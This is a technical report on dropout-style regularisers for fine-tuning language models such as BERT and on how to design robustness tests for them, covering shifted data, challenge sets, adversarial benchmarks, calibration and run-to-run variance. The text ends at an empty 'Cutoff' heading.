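# Dropout-style regularisers for fine-tuning language models and their effect on robustness

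## Fine-tuning, dropout and the kinds of robustness at stake

Dropout trains a neural network with a random part of it removed at every step. It is a regulariser, meaning a change to training meant to improve performance on unseen data rather than fit to the training set. This report covers five dropout-style regularisers for language models: word dropout, DropHead, LayerDrop, HiddenCut and R-Drop. The first four delete words, attention heads, layers and spans of internal representations, respectively, during training. R-Drop penalises a model when its predictions change depending on which parts are missing. The papers that introduced the last four methods date from 2019 to 2021, when the usual model for tasks such as classification was an encoder like BERT, which reads a whole text at once. The models behind chatbots instead write text one piece at a time.

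### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages. They first pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia. In this stage they hid 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained the model to predict them from the context on both sides, and also to classify whether one passage really followed another. They then fine-tuned the model by adding a small output layer for each task and adjusting all the weights, old and new, on labelled examples. Three passes over the data were enough for the standard language-understanding tasks, and each fine-tuning run took at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPUs. In this report, "plain fine-tuning" means this procedure with only its default dropout and weight decay, which pulls the weights mildly towards zero.

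The model has far more weights than the task has labelled examples. BERT-base has 110 million weights and BERT-large has 340 million. SST-2, a standard set of film review sentences marked positive or negative, has about 67,000 training examples, or roughly one for every 1,600 weights in the base model and every 5,000 in the large one. RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, has only 2,500. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on development data.

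With so many weights, many different settings fit the training set almost perfectly. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, pointed out that almost all of these settings do worse on held-out data because they overfit, meaning they fit accidents of the sample as well as the real pattern. The weight count exaggerates this danger for a pretrained model, which starts from useful values and needs to learn few weights from scratch. Even so, some models leave much of their internal information unused and predict from spurious patterns, which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *HiddenCut*, attribute to the gap between model size and the amount of task data.

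A spurious pattern, or shortcut, can cause errors even when a model does not overfit in the narrow sense. Suppose a sentiment classifier learns to treat "not" as a sign of a bad review because reviewers on one website mostly use the word that way. It will score well on held-out reviews from that website but still misread "not a dull moment". In-distribution accuracy, which is measured on held-out data from the same source as the training data, cannot reveal this error. Dropout's inventors designed it to reduce overfitting, so it does not necessarily remove shortcuts.

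### The parts of a transformer

BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers that all have the same structure. The model first splits a text into L tokens and represents each as a vector of D numbers, which gives a matrix with L rows and D columns. Each layer transforms this matrix into another of the same size. The row for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. BERT-base has 12 layers and a D of 768, so a 20-token sentence is represented by 15,360 numbers after each layer. BERT-large has 24 layers and a D of 1,024. For classification, the output layer uses only one row of the last matrix, which belongs to a special token that the model places in front of every text, so the other tokens can affect the result only through their influence on that row.

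Attention heads carry it there. Each head multiplies the incoming matrix by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so a token's new vector is a weighted average of the value vectors of all tokens. BERT-base runs 12 heads side by side in every layer and BERT-large runs 16. The layer joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. In principle every head can pick up a different kind of relation between words. In practice, as Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduled DropHead*, recount from earlier research, a small number of heads often does most of the work.

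After attention comes a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Both sub-layers have a residual connection, which adds the sub-layer's input to its output, followed by normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019), which introduced LayerDrop, starts from this design. Because the residual path carries the hidden states forward, training can skip a whole layer and pass its input to the next one. Training can also delete input tokens, heads inside a layer, or blocks of rows in the L by D matrix between layers.

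### Standard dropout

Ordinary dropout works on a much finer scale, the single number. Hinton and colleagues left out each hidden unit (one entry of a hidden vector) with a probability of 0.5, and drew a new random choice every time the network saw a training example. Write h for a vector of hidden units and q for the drop rate, the probability that a given unit disappears. Dropout then replaces h during training with

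h̃ = (m ⊙ h) / (1 − q)

Here m is a random mask of the same length as h. Each entry is independently 1 with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

If h = (3, −6, 9, 1.5), the drop rate is 0.25 and the mask is (1, 0, 1, 1), masking gives (3, 0, 9, 1.5). Dividing by the keep rate of 0.75 then gives h̃ = (4, 0, 12, 2). This division keeps each entry's average over many masks equal to its original value. The first entry, for example, is 4 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 3. At inference, when the trained model is in use, dropout is switched off and h passes through unchanged.

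In *Dropout*, the fuller account of the method, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) multiplied the weights by the retention probability at test time instead of rescaling the surviving units during training. They note that the two versions are equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are scaled to match. Their p is the probability of keeping a unit, as in the R-Drop paper, while BERT's "dropout probability" of 0.1 is the probability of removing one. Anyone copying a setting from one paper into another's code should check which is meant, since a keep probability of 0.1 would remove 90% of the units.

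BERT uses a dropout rate of 0.1 in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so newer methods for fine-tuning such a model have to improve on a baseline that already includes dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that more recent open models such as LLaMA have no reported dropout in pretraining. Researchers still study dropout in later training stages. For example, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies it as a way to retain earlier capabilities.

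Srivastava and colleagues worried that the noise from dropout during fine-tuning might erase the information that pretraining had stored in the weights. This happened when they used learning rates suited to training from scratch, but smaller rates seemed to preserve the information.

### Why random deletion might help

The original explanation for why dropout helps is that it reduces co-adaptation. In ordinary training, each unit changes in response to what all the others are doing, so one unit can come to correct another's mistakes. This works on the training set, where both units behave as expected, but the pair may fail together on new text. Dropout randomly removes units during training, so each unit has to be useful alongside many different selections of the others. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to succeed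 than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly, especially when conditions change. The change they had in mind, though, was mostly the step from training data to test data of the same kind.

Dropout can also be read as averaging over many models. Each mask leaves a thinned network made of the surviving units. With n units there are 2ⁿ possible masks, far too many for training to use more than a tiny fraction. All the thinned networks share one set of weights, so a step that improves one of them changes the others too. Averaging the predictions of different models usually beats a single model, and the full network stands in for that average at test time with little computation. Hinton and colleagues state that, for a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, the full network gives the average exactly if the average is the geometric mean of the thinned networks'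 predicted probabilities. In a transformer, which has many layers, the full network only approximates the average.

The earlier vector h shows where the approximation fails. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds the first two entries of h and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. With dropout off, the sum is 3 − 6 = −3, so the unit outputs 0. With dropout on, the sum is positive only when the first entry survives and the second does not, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The output is then 4. The average output in training is therefore 0.75, while the full network outputs 0, even though rescaling keeps each input's average equal to its value without dropout.

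*R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from this mismatch. Training lowers the average loss of the thinned networks, but the user gets the full network. Ordinary dropout also does nothing to stop two thinned networks from giving different predictions for the same sentence.

Chen and colleagues raise a different objection, specific to language. Neighbouring words carry overlapping information, and attention moves information between tokens, so the network can often work out a deleted unit's value from the units around it. If they're right, deleting scattered units hides very little, and a regulariser has to remove larger and more connected pieces. They also object that standard dropout treats every unit as equally important, whatever the task. But larger deletions can remove the one word that decides the label, so the model trains on a sentence that no longer supports that label.

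### What "robustness" can mean

Papers on these methods use "robustness" for several properties, and an improvement in one is weak evidence about another. In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) criticise most studies for looking at a single property, and they measure four alongside in-distribution accuracy. Research on these properties has remained separate. For example, *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) still reviews adversarial robustness, calibration and distribution shift as distinct lines of work.

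Shift accuracy is accuracy on datasets for the same task from other sources or domains. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews should also work on restaurant reviews. Vocabulary, length and style all change at once in such a test, but the new examples aren't designed to make the model fail.

Challenge sets are more targeted, with examples edited or generated so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. Some of the sets that Chen and colleagues use contain film reviews with small edits that reverse the sentiment. Another, PAWS-QQP, pairs sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning, which exposes a model that judges meaning by word overlap. A low score on such a set shows that the model relies on that shortcut, but a high score is little evidence about whether it relies on others.

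Adversarial accuracy is accuracy on text that someone has altered or written to make a model fail, while the correct label stays clear to people. An attack program may swap words for near-synonyms until the prediction changes, or people may repeatedly write sentences and test them on a live model. In practice, this category overlaps with challenge sets. Chen and colleagues count Adversarial NLI, a human-written collection of this kind, as out-of-distribution data, whereas Kim and colleagues count data from the same source towards adversarial robustness. Two papers can therefore give different names to gains that rest partly on the same evidence.

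Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A classifier that labels 100 reviews with 95 per cent confidence in each and gets 85 right is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. A model can be accurate and badly calibrated, or the reverse. Poor calibration can also distort robustness tests. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how a badly miscalibrated model can appear to resist attacks, and recalibrates models at test time to counter the effect.

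Anomaly detection tests whether the model's confidence separates inputs like its training data from foreign ones. For example, a sentiment model trained on reviews should be less confident on text that isn't a review. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen foreign one. On a scale of 0 to 100, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. The score doesn't use the correct labels.

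Tolerance of removed heads or layers is a different property from all of these. The test removes parts of the model, usually to make it smaller or faster, and measures how much accuracy remains on unchanged text. A model could lose half its layers without harm and still rely on every shortcut that a challenge set tests for. A model trained with layers missing should also be expected to do well on this test, because it was trained under the same conditions. Dropping layers doesn't expose the model to text from a new domain, such as restaurant reviews, so any gain in accuracy under distribution shift has to come about indirectly. Zhou and colleagues report tolerance of pruned heads separately from task accuracy, while the title of the LayerDrop paper gives the removal of layers as its aim.

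The table gives the failure each method was meant to prevent. For word dropout, it gives the purpose by which Kim and colleagues classify the method, which is to simulate disturbed input.

| Method | What it removes or constrains | Failure in view |
|---|---|---|
| Word dropout | Random words of the input | Predictions that break when the input is disturbed |
| DropHead | Whole attention heads | A few heads dominate, and heads depend too closely on one another |
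| LayerDrop | Whole layers | A trained model that cannot be made shallower on demand |
| HiddenCut | Hidden states of a run of neighbouring tokens | The network recovers deleted units from their neighbours, relies on spurious patterns and generalises poorly to other data |
| R-Drop | The difference between the predictions of two thinned passes over the same input | Mismatch between the thinned networks in training and the full network in use |

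## Setting up a robustness test before choosing a method

Robustness scores depend on the choice of test and, to a surprising degree, on luck in training, so it is safer to settle the test before comparing methods. The first step is to name the failure that matters, and the second is to pick test sets that expose it. The third is to fix the baseline, the number of training runs and the rule for choosing settings, all before training the candidates. Anyone who picks the tests after seeing the results can easily find a winner by chance. If a regulariser has no effect and is compared with plain fine-tuning on ten independent test sets, it still has about a one in five chance of coming out ahead by more than two standard errors on at least one of them.

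### Matching the test to the failure

A robustness test should target a concrete failure. A shop that trains a sentiment classifier on film reviews and runs it on product reviews needs to measure the classifier's shift accuracy. A website that merges duplicate questions may worry that its model will merge any two questions with the same words, and it can test for this with a challenge set. A forum whose users reword banned posts until the filter lets them through needs to measure the filter's adversarial accuracy.

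Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, examined whether gains in robustness to attacks extend to unfamiliar data, and vice versa. They tried two ways of cleaning up or rewriting a model's input, one designed for each problem. Scores on the two kinds of benchmark showed no clear relation for the smaller Llama 2 model, moved in opposite directions for the larger one and rose together for Mixtral. Each correlation rests on a handful of combinations, and one of the unfamiliar-data benchmarks had only 100 examples, so the pattern may not hold up, but it gives no reason to assume that gains on one kind of benchmark carry over to the other.

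### Shifted data: GLUE-X

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides a ready-made collection of tests for shift accuracy. It extends GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, with 15 test sets drawn from other sources. A model trains on the usual GLUE data for one of eight tasks and then takes the new tests for the same task, with no further training. For example, sentiment models trained on SST-2 classify full-length film reviews from IMDb and customer reviews from Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. Models trained on CoLA, a grammaticality task, judge whether sentences from school English exams are grammatical.

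The study fine-tuned 19 models and only prompted two others, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned models scored an average of 20.05 per cent lower on GLUE-X than on GLUE, in relative terms. ELECTRA-large, the best of them, fell from 89.18 to 74.62, a loss of 14.56 points or 16.33 per cent. People scored 81.3 according to the paper's introduction and 80.14 according to its results tables, on samples of 1,000 examples per test set.

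The scores behind these averages differ widely between tasks. On the shifted sentiment data, ELECTRA-large scored 94.67, above the human score of 92.36, so a regulariser has little left to improve there. On CoLA, its score fell from 74.33 to 37.85, on a correlation scale where 0 is chance. CoLA alone accounts for nearly a third of the fall in the model's average. The scores for tasks that resemble the intended use are therefore much more useful than a single GLUE-X average.

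Across models, GLUE-X scores mostly rise roughly linearly with GLUE scores, although the relation was inverse for MRPC, a small paraphrase task. For example, moving from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large adds 2.56 points on GLUE and 2.89 on GLUE-X. A regulariser that adds one point to both in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift has therefore probably just made the model better in general. A claim about robustness in particular needs a larger gain under shift than the in-distribution gain would predict. The linear relation is only a rough guide, since it comes from comparing different pretrained models and a regulariser changes how one model is fine-tuned.

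### Challenge sets and edited examples

HANS tests models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) built it around three shortcuts. The broadest is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains every word of the second. This gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". A narrower shortcut is to assume this only when the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply that the actor danced. The narrowest also requires that run to be a complete clause or phrase. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply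 that the artist slept.

HANS has 1,000 examples from each of 30 templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer for half of them. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 100 per cent on that half, 0 on the other and 50 overall. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) explains that only the non-entailment half is a real challenge, so that half needs its own score. Training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcuts, because its training set has 2,158 examples that fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. Dropping heads or layers doesn't change that ratio.

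PAWS-QQP is a similar test for models that detect duplicate questions. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) describe in *PAWS* how they used a program to swap words in real questions from Quora, then had people judge whether the questions in each new pair meant the same thing. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but differ in meaning. BERT fine-tuned on ordinary Quora pairs scored over 90 per cent on ordinary pairs but 33 per cent on the 677 test pairs of PAWS-QQP.

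BERT's score of 33 per cent on PAWS-QQP is about what a model would get by labelling every pair a paraphrase, since only 31.3 per cent of the pairs are paraphrases. A model that labelled every pair a non-paraphrase would score about 69 per cent without using word order at all. A regulariser could therefore raise the score sharply just by making the model label more pairs as non-paraphrases. Reporting accuracy separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases would reveal this. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score to 85 per cent, so BERT can learn the distinction when the training data include such pairs.

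*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes contrast sets for ten datasets, which experts built by making small edits to existing test examples, usually to change the correct label. Most of the original wording stays in place, so a model that relies on a telltale word will tend to repeat its old answer. The paper proposes a stricter score than accuracy, called consistency, which counts a set only if the model gets every version in it right. A model that gets three of four versions right has an accuracy of 75 per cent on that set but scores zero for consistency.

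Crowd workers wrote the counterfactually edited film reviews, changing as little of each original as they could. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, also edited sentence pairs for inference. A model trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4 per cent on unedited test pairs and 54.3 per cent after edits to the first sentence. BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones with 77.3 per cent accuracy, so the edits evidently leave traces of style, which might account for some of a model's errors. It helps to report accuracy on the originals and the edited versions side by side, since each original shares its subject and most of its text with its edited version.

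### Live attacks and fixed adversarial examples

TextFooler attacks the model under test by swapping words, so each model gets its own adversarial examples. Adversarial NLI and AdvGLUE are fixed collections. For Adversarial NLI, people wrote inference examples over several rounds to fool a model, as Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) describe in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*. AdvGLUE's examples come from 14 attack methods applied to GLUE-style tasks, and people then checked them.

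A live attack measures how hard it is to find errors in this model with a given attack and number of attempts, while a fixed collection measures how many of another model's errors this one shares. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process because examples chosen to fool one model reflect that model's quirks. Those quirks can distort a comparison of regularisers. If the examples were chosen to fool a plainly fine-tuned RoBERTa, the baseline closely resembles the model they targeted, and almost any change to training may look like an improvement.

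A paper's "TextFooler" score may come from a live attack or from ready-made examples, since AdvGLUE++, an enlarged version of AdvGLUE, includes TextFooler examples. In a live attack, every method should face the same limit on attempts and the same rules about which swaps are allowed. Someone should also read a sample of the altered texts to check that the labels still hold, and check whether poor calibration explains any apparent resistance.

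### Tests that still separate models

A robustness test is of little use if every method scores near the top. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on five inference benchmarks, with worked examples in the prompt. HANS and MNLI still separated small models from large ones. The hardest benchmark was the third round of Adversarial NLI, where no model exceeded 70 per cent. They also read 40 MNLI answers marked wrong for the largest Llama model, and all 40 left some room for interpretation. Small gains near the top of MNLI may therefore mean little.

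These results date from November 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so 70 per cent is not necessarily a ceiling. The tests leave more room for improvement in encoders, as the larger models in the study scored far above a fine-tuned BERT on Adversarial NLI. No common standard has replaced these older sets. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe evaluation as fragmented, with no unified metrics or benchmarks, so the choice of test still has to depend on the intended use.

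### How large a difference has to be

Accuracy on a test set is an estimate from a limited sample. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 600 examples and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 600) = 0.0163, or about 1.6 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side give a rough 95 per cent range of 76.7 to 83.3 per cent. If two models were each tested on a separate sample of this size, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be 2.3 points, and a gap of less than about 4.6 points could easily be due to chance.

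Two methods tested on the same examples allow a more precise comparison, since only the examples on which they disagree matter. Let b be the number that only the regularised model gets right and c the number that only the baseline gets right. The gain is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With 600 examples, b = 36 and c = 24, the gain is 2.0 points and the standard error is 1.3, so the gain could still be due to chance. This calculation needs the models' predictions for individual examples, which are therefore worth saving.

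The next table applies the first formula to some of the sets above, using plausible accuracies. The size of the edited review set comes from *PairCFR* (2024).

| Test set | Examples | Accuracy assumed | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited film reviews, test part | 488 | 90% | 1.4 |
| PAWS-QQP | 677 | 33% | 1.8 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 60% | 0.3 |
| Flipkart reviews in GLUE-X | 205,041 | 90% | 0.07 |

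The figure for HANS is far too optimistic. Its examples come from only 30 templates, so they aren't independent, and the formula leaves out random variation between training runs.

### How many training runs

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. To measure the effect of these choices, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In-distribution accuracy stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On the HANS examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent, with a mean of 28 per cent and a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged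 from 0 to 66 per cent.

With a standard deviation of 12 points and five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two averages is 12 × √(2/5), or 7.6 points. A true gain of five points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points, half the size of that gain, would take about 46 runs of each method. Five runs per method are therefore too few to support strong claims about this part of HANS.

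The overall HANS score is steadier because it includes categories on which the runs agree. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020), Zhou, Nie and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points over ten BERT runs, against 0.24 on MNLI. They also worked out where the variation comes from. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 otherwise. Over many runs, the variance of the accuracy on N examples is

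Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first term measures how much each example varies on its own, and the second measures how much examples vary together. On MNLI, the square roots of the two terms are similar, at 0.18 and 0.16 points. On HANS, they are 0.10 and 1.51 points. A run that gets one example from a template right tends to get the others right too, so adding more examples from the same template would hardly make the score more stable.

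An average over runs can also hide two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reviews later work on the same 100 BERT models. Some had learned to use sentence structure, while others treated a sentence much like an unordered set of words. The two groups were in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. A regulariser could raise the average by moving more runs into the better group without improving any run already there, and plotting every run would make this visible.

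### The baseline and the selection rule

The baseline should be plain fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights and on the same data. If a new method needs more computation per step, a second baseline with the same total computation shows whether longer training would have done as well. The selection rule specifies the data used to choose the drop rate, learning rate and stopping point.

Choosing models on in-distribution data supports the strongest claim, that the method helps on data nobody had seen during tuning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues chose their GLUE-X models this way. It suits someone who can't foresee how the data will change, but in-distribution accuracy may be a poor guide to which version of a model is more robust. Zhou, Nie and colleagues tracked scores during training and found rank correlations above 0.95 among the standard MNLI and SNLI sets, but low correlations between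 these sets and many challenge sets.

Selecting models on shifted data can raise scores without any change to the training method. Zhou, Nie and colleagues used 80 per cent of each challenge set to pick the best checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in training, and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. Compared with picking on MNLI, this raised BERT's average from 61.6 to 64.3 per cent on HANS and from 41.1 to 48.2 per cent on a set of sentence pairs whose labels depend on numbers. If someone tuned a regulariser on shifted data and the baseline on in-distribution data, gains like these would appear to come from the regulariser.

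Tuning on labelled examples from the target domain is fine when they exist, but the claim then covers only people who have such examples, and the baseline must be tuned on them too. A fair comparison would also try adding them to the training data, which helped BERT a great deal on PAWS. A compromise is to tune on one shifted set, such as Yelp reviews, and test on another, such as Amazon reviews. That supports a claim about new domains for people who already have labelled data from one other domain.

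The number of settings tried also matters. Suppose a regulariser has three possible drop rates and three possible loss weights, and none of the nine combinations is better than the baseline. With one run each and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the nine will beat the true average by about 2.2 points by luck. Anyone who picks that run by its test score and reports the same score will claim a gain that doesn't exist. Researchers can avoid this by giving the baseline as many trials as the regulariser, choosing settings on separate data, and then training the chosen settings again with fresh seeds.

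## Dropping words or spans from the input

Word dropout removes random words from each training example but keeps the label. A sentiment model might train on "a dull and lifeless film" in one pass over the data and on "a lifeless film" in the next. Researchers use the name for several different operations, which don't all have the same purpose.

### Three versions from 2015

Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, introduced word dropout for deep averaging networks. Such a network averages the vectors of all the words in a text, ignoring their order, and passes the average through a few layers to a classifier. During training, they left random words out of the average. If v_w is the vector of word w, and r_w is 1 when the word stays and 0 when it goes, the network computes

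z = Σ r_w v_w / Σ r_w

The average covers only the words that stay, so each of them gains weight. One of the paper's examples is "the crab rangoon was especially horrible". Suppose that one entry of the vector for "horrible" is −6 and the same entry is 0 for the other five words. The average for that entry is −1 over the whole sentence, −1.5 without "the" and "was", and 0 without "horrible".

A word dropout rate of 0.3 raised accuracy on quiz questions about history by almost three points but barely improved accuracy on sentiment. In recursive networks, which combine words along a parse tree, word dropout made no significant difference on sentiment and slightly lowered accuracy on the quiz questions. The paper defines p as the probability of keeping a word in its formula but uses it as the probability of dropping one in its experiments.

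Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, used word dropout in a setup closer to modern fine-tuning. They pretrained a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time, to reproduce unlabelled texts, and then trained it on labelled ones. They dropped 50 per cent of the words in one-sentence film reviews and 75 per cent in newsgroup emails, which averaged 267 words. They also dropped most of the entries in the word vectors, so their error rates don't show how much word dropout contributed. On a dataset with 560,000 training examples, they used no dropout on the input because overfitting wasn't a problem.

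Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, regularised the embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for each word in the vocabulary. They set random rows to zero and kept the same choice for the whole text, so a dropped word disappears everywhere. "The dog and the cat" can lose both copies of "the", but never just one. This makes a repeated keyword more likely to disappear completely. If a review contains "horrible" three times, dropping each copy independently at a rate of 0.1 removes all three in one of every 1,000 passes on average, while dropping the word everywhere at once, at the same rate, removes them in one of every ten.

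When Gal and Ghahramani added this embedding dropout to another group's large language model, its test perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, fell from 118.7 to 86.0. In their sentiment experiments, their full dropout method prevented overfitting on 5,000 film reviews, but one type of recurrent network reached its lowest test error with no regularisation, after only two passes over the data.

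Word dropout has also been used in text generation, for a different purpose. Bowman and colleagues used it in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) to weaken the decoder, the part of a model that writes the text, so that it would rely more on a vector summarising the whole sentence. As *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains, they replaced some of the preceding words with an "unknown word" token. When they hid every preceding word, the output was no longer plausible English. Good results in text generation are weak evidence about how word dropout affects classification, where nobody is trying to weaken part of the model.

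### The procedure and a worked sentence

For a classifier such as BERT, word dropout with a drop rate of q works as follows.

1. Each time a training example comes up, mark each word with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Leave the special tokens alone, since the output layer reads one of them. If every word is marked, draw again.
3. Delete the marked words, replace them or set their vectors to zero.
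4. Train on the result with the original label.
5. At inference, use the full text.

BERT splits rare words into pieces and can often guess a missing piece from the rest of the word, so it is safer to drop whole words.

If each word is dropped independently with probability q, the ten-word sentence "The second half of the film is not very good", labelled negative, loses 10q words on average. The sentence reads as praise if it loses "not", the word that decides the label, but keeps "good", which happens with probability q(1 − q).

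| | Drop rate 0.1 | Drop rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of words lost | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that the sentence stays intact | 35% | 3% |
| Chance of losing "not" | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of losing "not" but keeping "good" | 9% | 21% |
| Chance of losing "not" at least once in three passes | 27% | 66% |

Word dropout is as likely to remove "not" from a long review as from a short one. The loss does less harm in a long review only because there is usually other evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

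### Deleting, replacing and zeroing

When a word is deleted, the later words move up one position, so if the remaining sentence is fluent, nothing in the input shows that a word is missing. If deletion produces "The second half of the film is very good" and the example keeps its original negative label, the model is trained on a wrong label.

Replacing a word with a mask or unknown token keeps the other words in place and marks the gap. BERT learned in pretraining to predict masked words from their context, so it can in principle allow for the possibility that the missing word is "not". But mask tokens don't normally appear in real text, so the model trains on inputs it won't see in use. *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification* (2018) describes the unknown-token version and notes that the remaining vectors need no rescaling because the length of the text doesn't change.

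Zeroing a word's embedding also keeps its place in the sequence, but how much it hides depends on the model. BERT represents each token as the sum of a word vector, a position vector and a segment vector, which marks the part of the input the token belongs to. Zeroing only the word vector leaves the position visible. Even if all three are zero, the token's row stays in the matrix, and attention in the next layer can fill it with information from neighbouring tokens. The model can then predict the missing word only from context.

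### Can word dropout stop reliance on keywords?

Gal and Ghahramani suggest that dropping words encourages a model not to depend on single words. If a model judges reviews only by the word "horrible", dropping that word leaves it without evidence, so training should push it to learn from "cold" and "greasy" as well.

Word dropout only weakly discourages a model from relying on a single keyword. At a drop rate of 0.1, the keyword remains nine times out of ten, and nothing in the training penalises the model for using it in those cases. Word dropout therefore prepares a model for texts in which the keyword is missing, but challenge sets usually contain texts in which the keyword is present and suggests the wrong answer. A model can learn other useful clues and still follow the misleading keyword in these texts.

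Uniform dropping also spends most of its deletions on words like "the" and "of". *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers* (2018) describes an adaptive version that drops influential words more often. It keeps a running average A(w) of the size of the training gradient for each word's vector, which tends to be larger for key terms, and drops the word with probability

P(w) = 1 − √(t / A(w))

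where t is a small constant such as 0.0001. A word with an average of 0.0004 then has a drop probability of 0.5, and one with an average of 0.0001 has a drop probability of zero. This is aimed much more directly at keywords, but a large gradient doesn't reveal whether a word is a shortcut or the real reason for the label. "Not" could easily be among the words it drops most.

*Deep Multitask Learning for Semantic Dependency Parsing* (2017) trains its parser to handle words outside its vocabulary by randomly replacing words with an unknown symbol. The probability of replacement is 0.25 / (1 + n), where n is the word's count in the training set. A word that occurs once has a 12.5 per cent chance of replacement, while one that occurs 99 times has a 0.25 per cent chance. The method therefore gives the parser almost no training on inputs with a common keyword missing.

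### When deletion changes the label

Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge that word dropout may remove a word as important as "horrible". They argue that most deletions do no harm because neutral words far outnumber those that predict the label. This argument is reasonable for long reviews with several opinion words, but weak for short sentences and for tasks in which small words determine the meaning.

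Word dropout can distort negation in two ways. Dropping "not" from "not very good" reverses the meaning, as in the worked sentence. Dropping "good" leaves "not very" with a negative label, which may teach the model that "not" itself signals a bad review. Word dropout could then strengthen the shortcut it was meant to weaken. The averaging network of Iyyer and colleagues treated "not" as strongly negative and misread "the movie was not bad", but a network that ignores word order would probably do so even without word dropout.

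CoLA, the grammaticality task, is an even harder case, because deleting one word from a grammatical sentence often makes it ungrammatical. "The cat slept on the mat" becomes "The cat slept the mat" but keeps the label "acceptable". Deletion can also repair a bad sentence, such as "The cat slept on on the mat". Because deleting almost any word can change the correct label, the argument that most words are neutral fails here.

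The damage from word dropout also depends on the model. *EUREKA* (2022), a system for recognising euphemisms, included a deep averaging network but omitted word dropout because it lowered performance in preliminary tests.

### Cutoff

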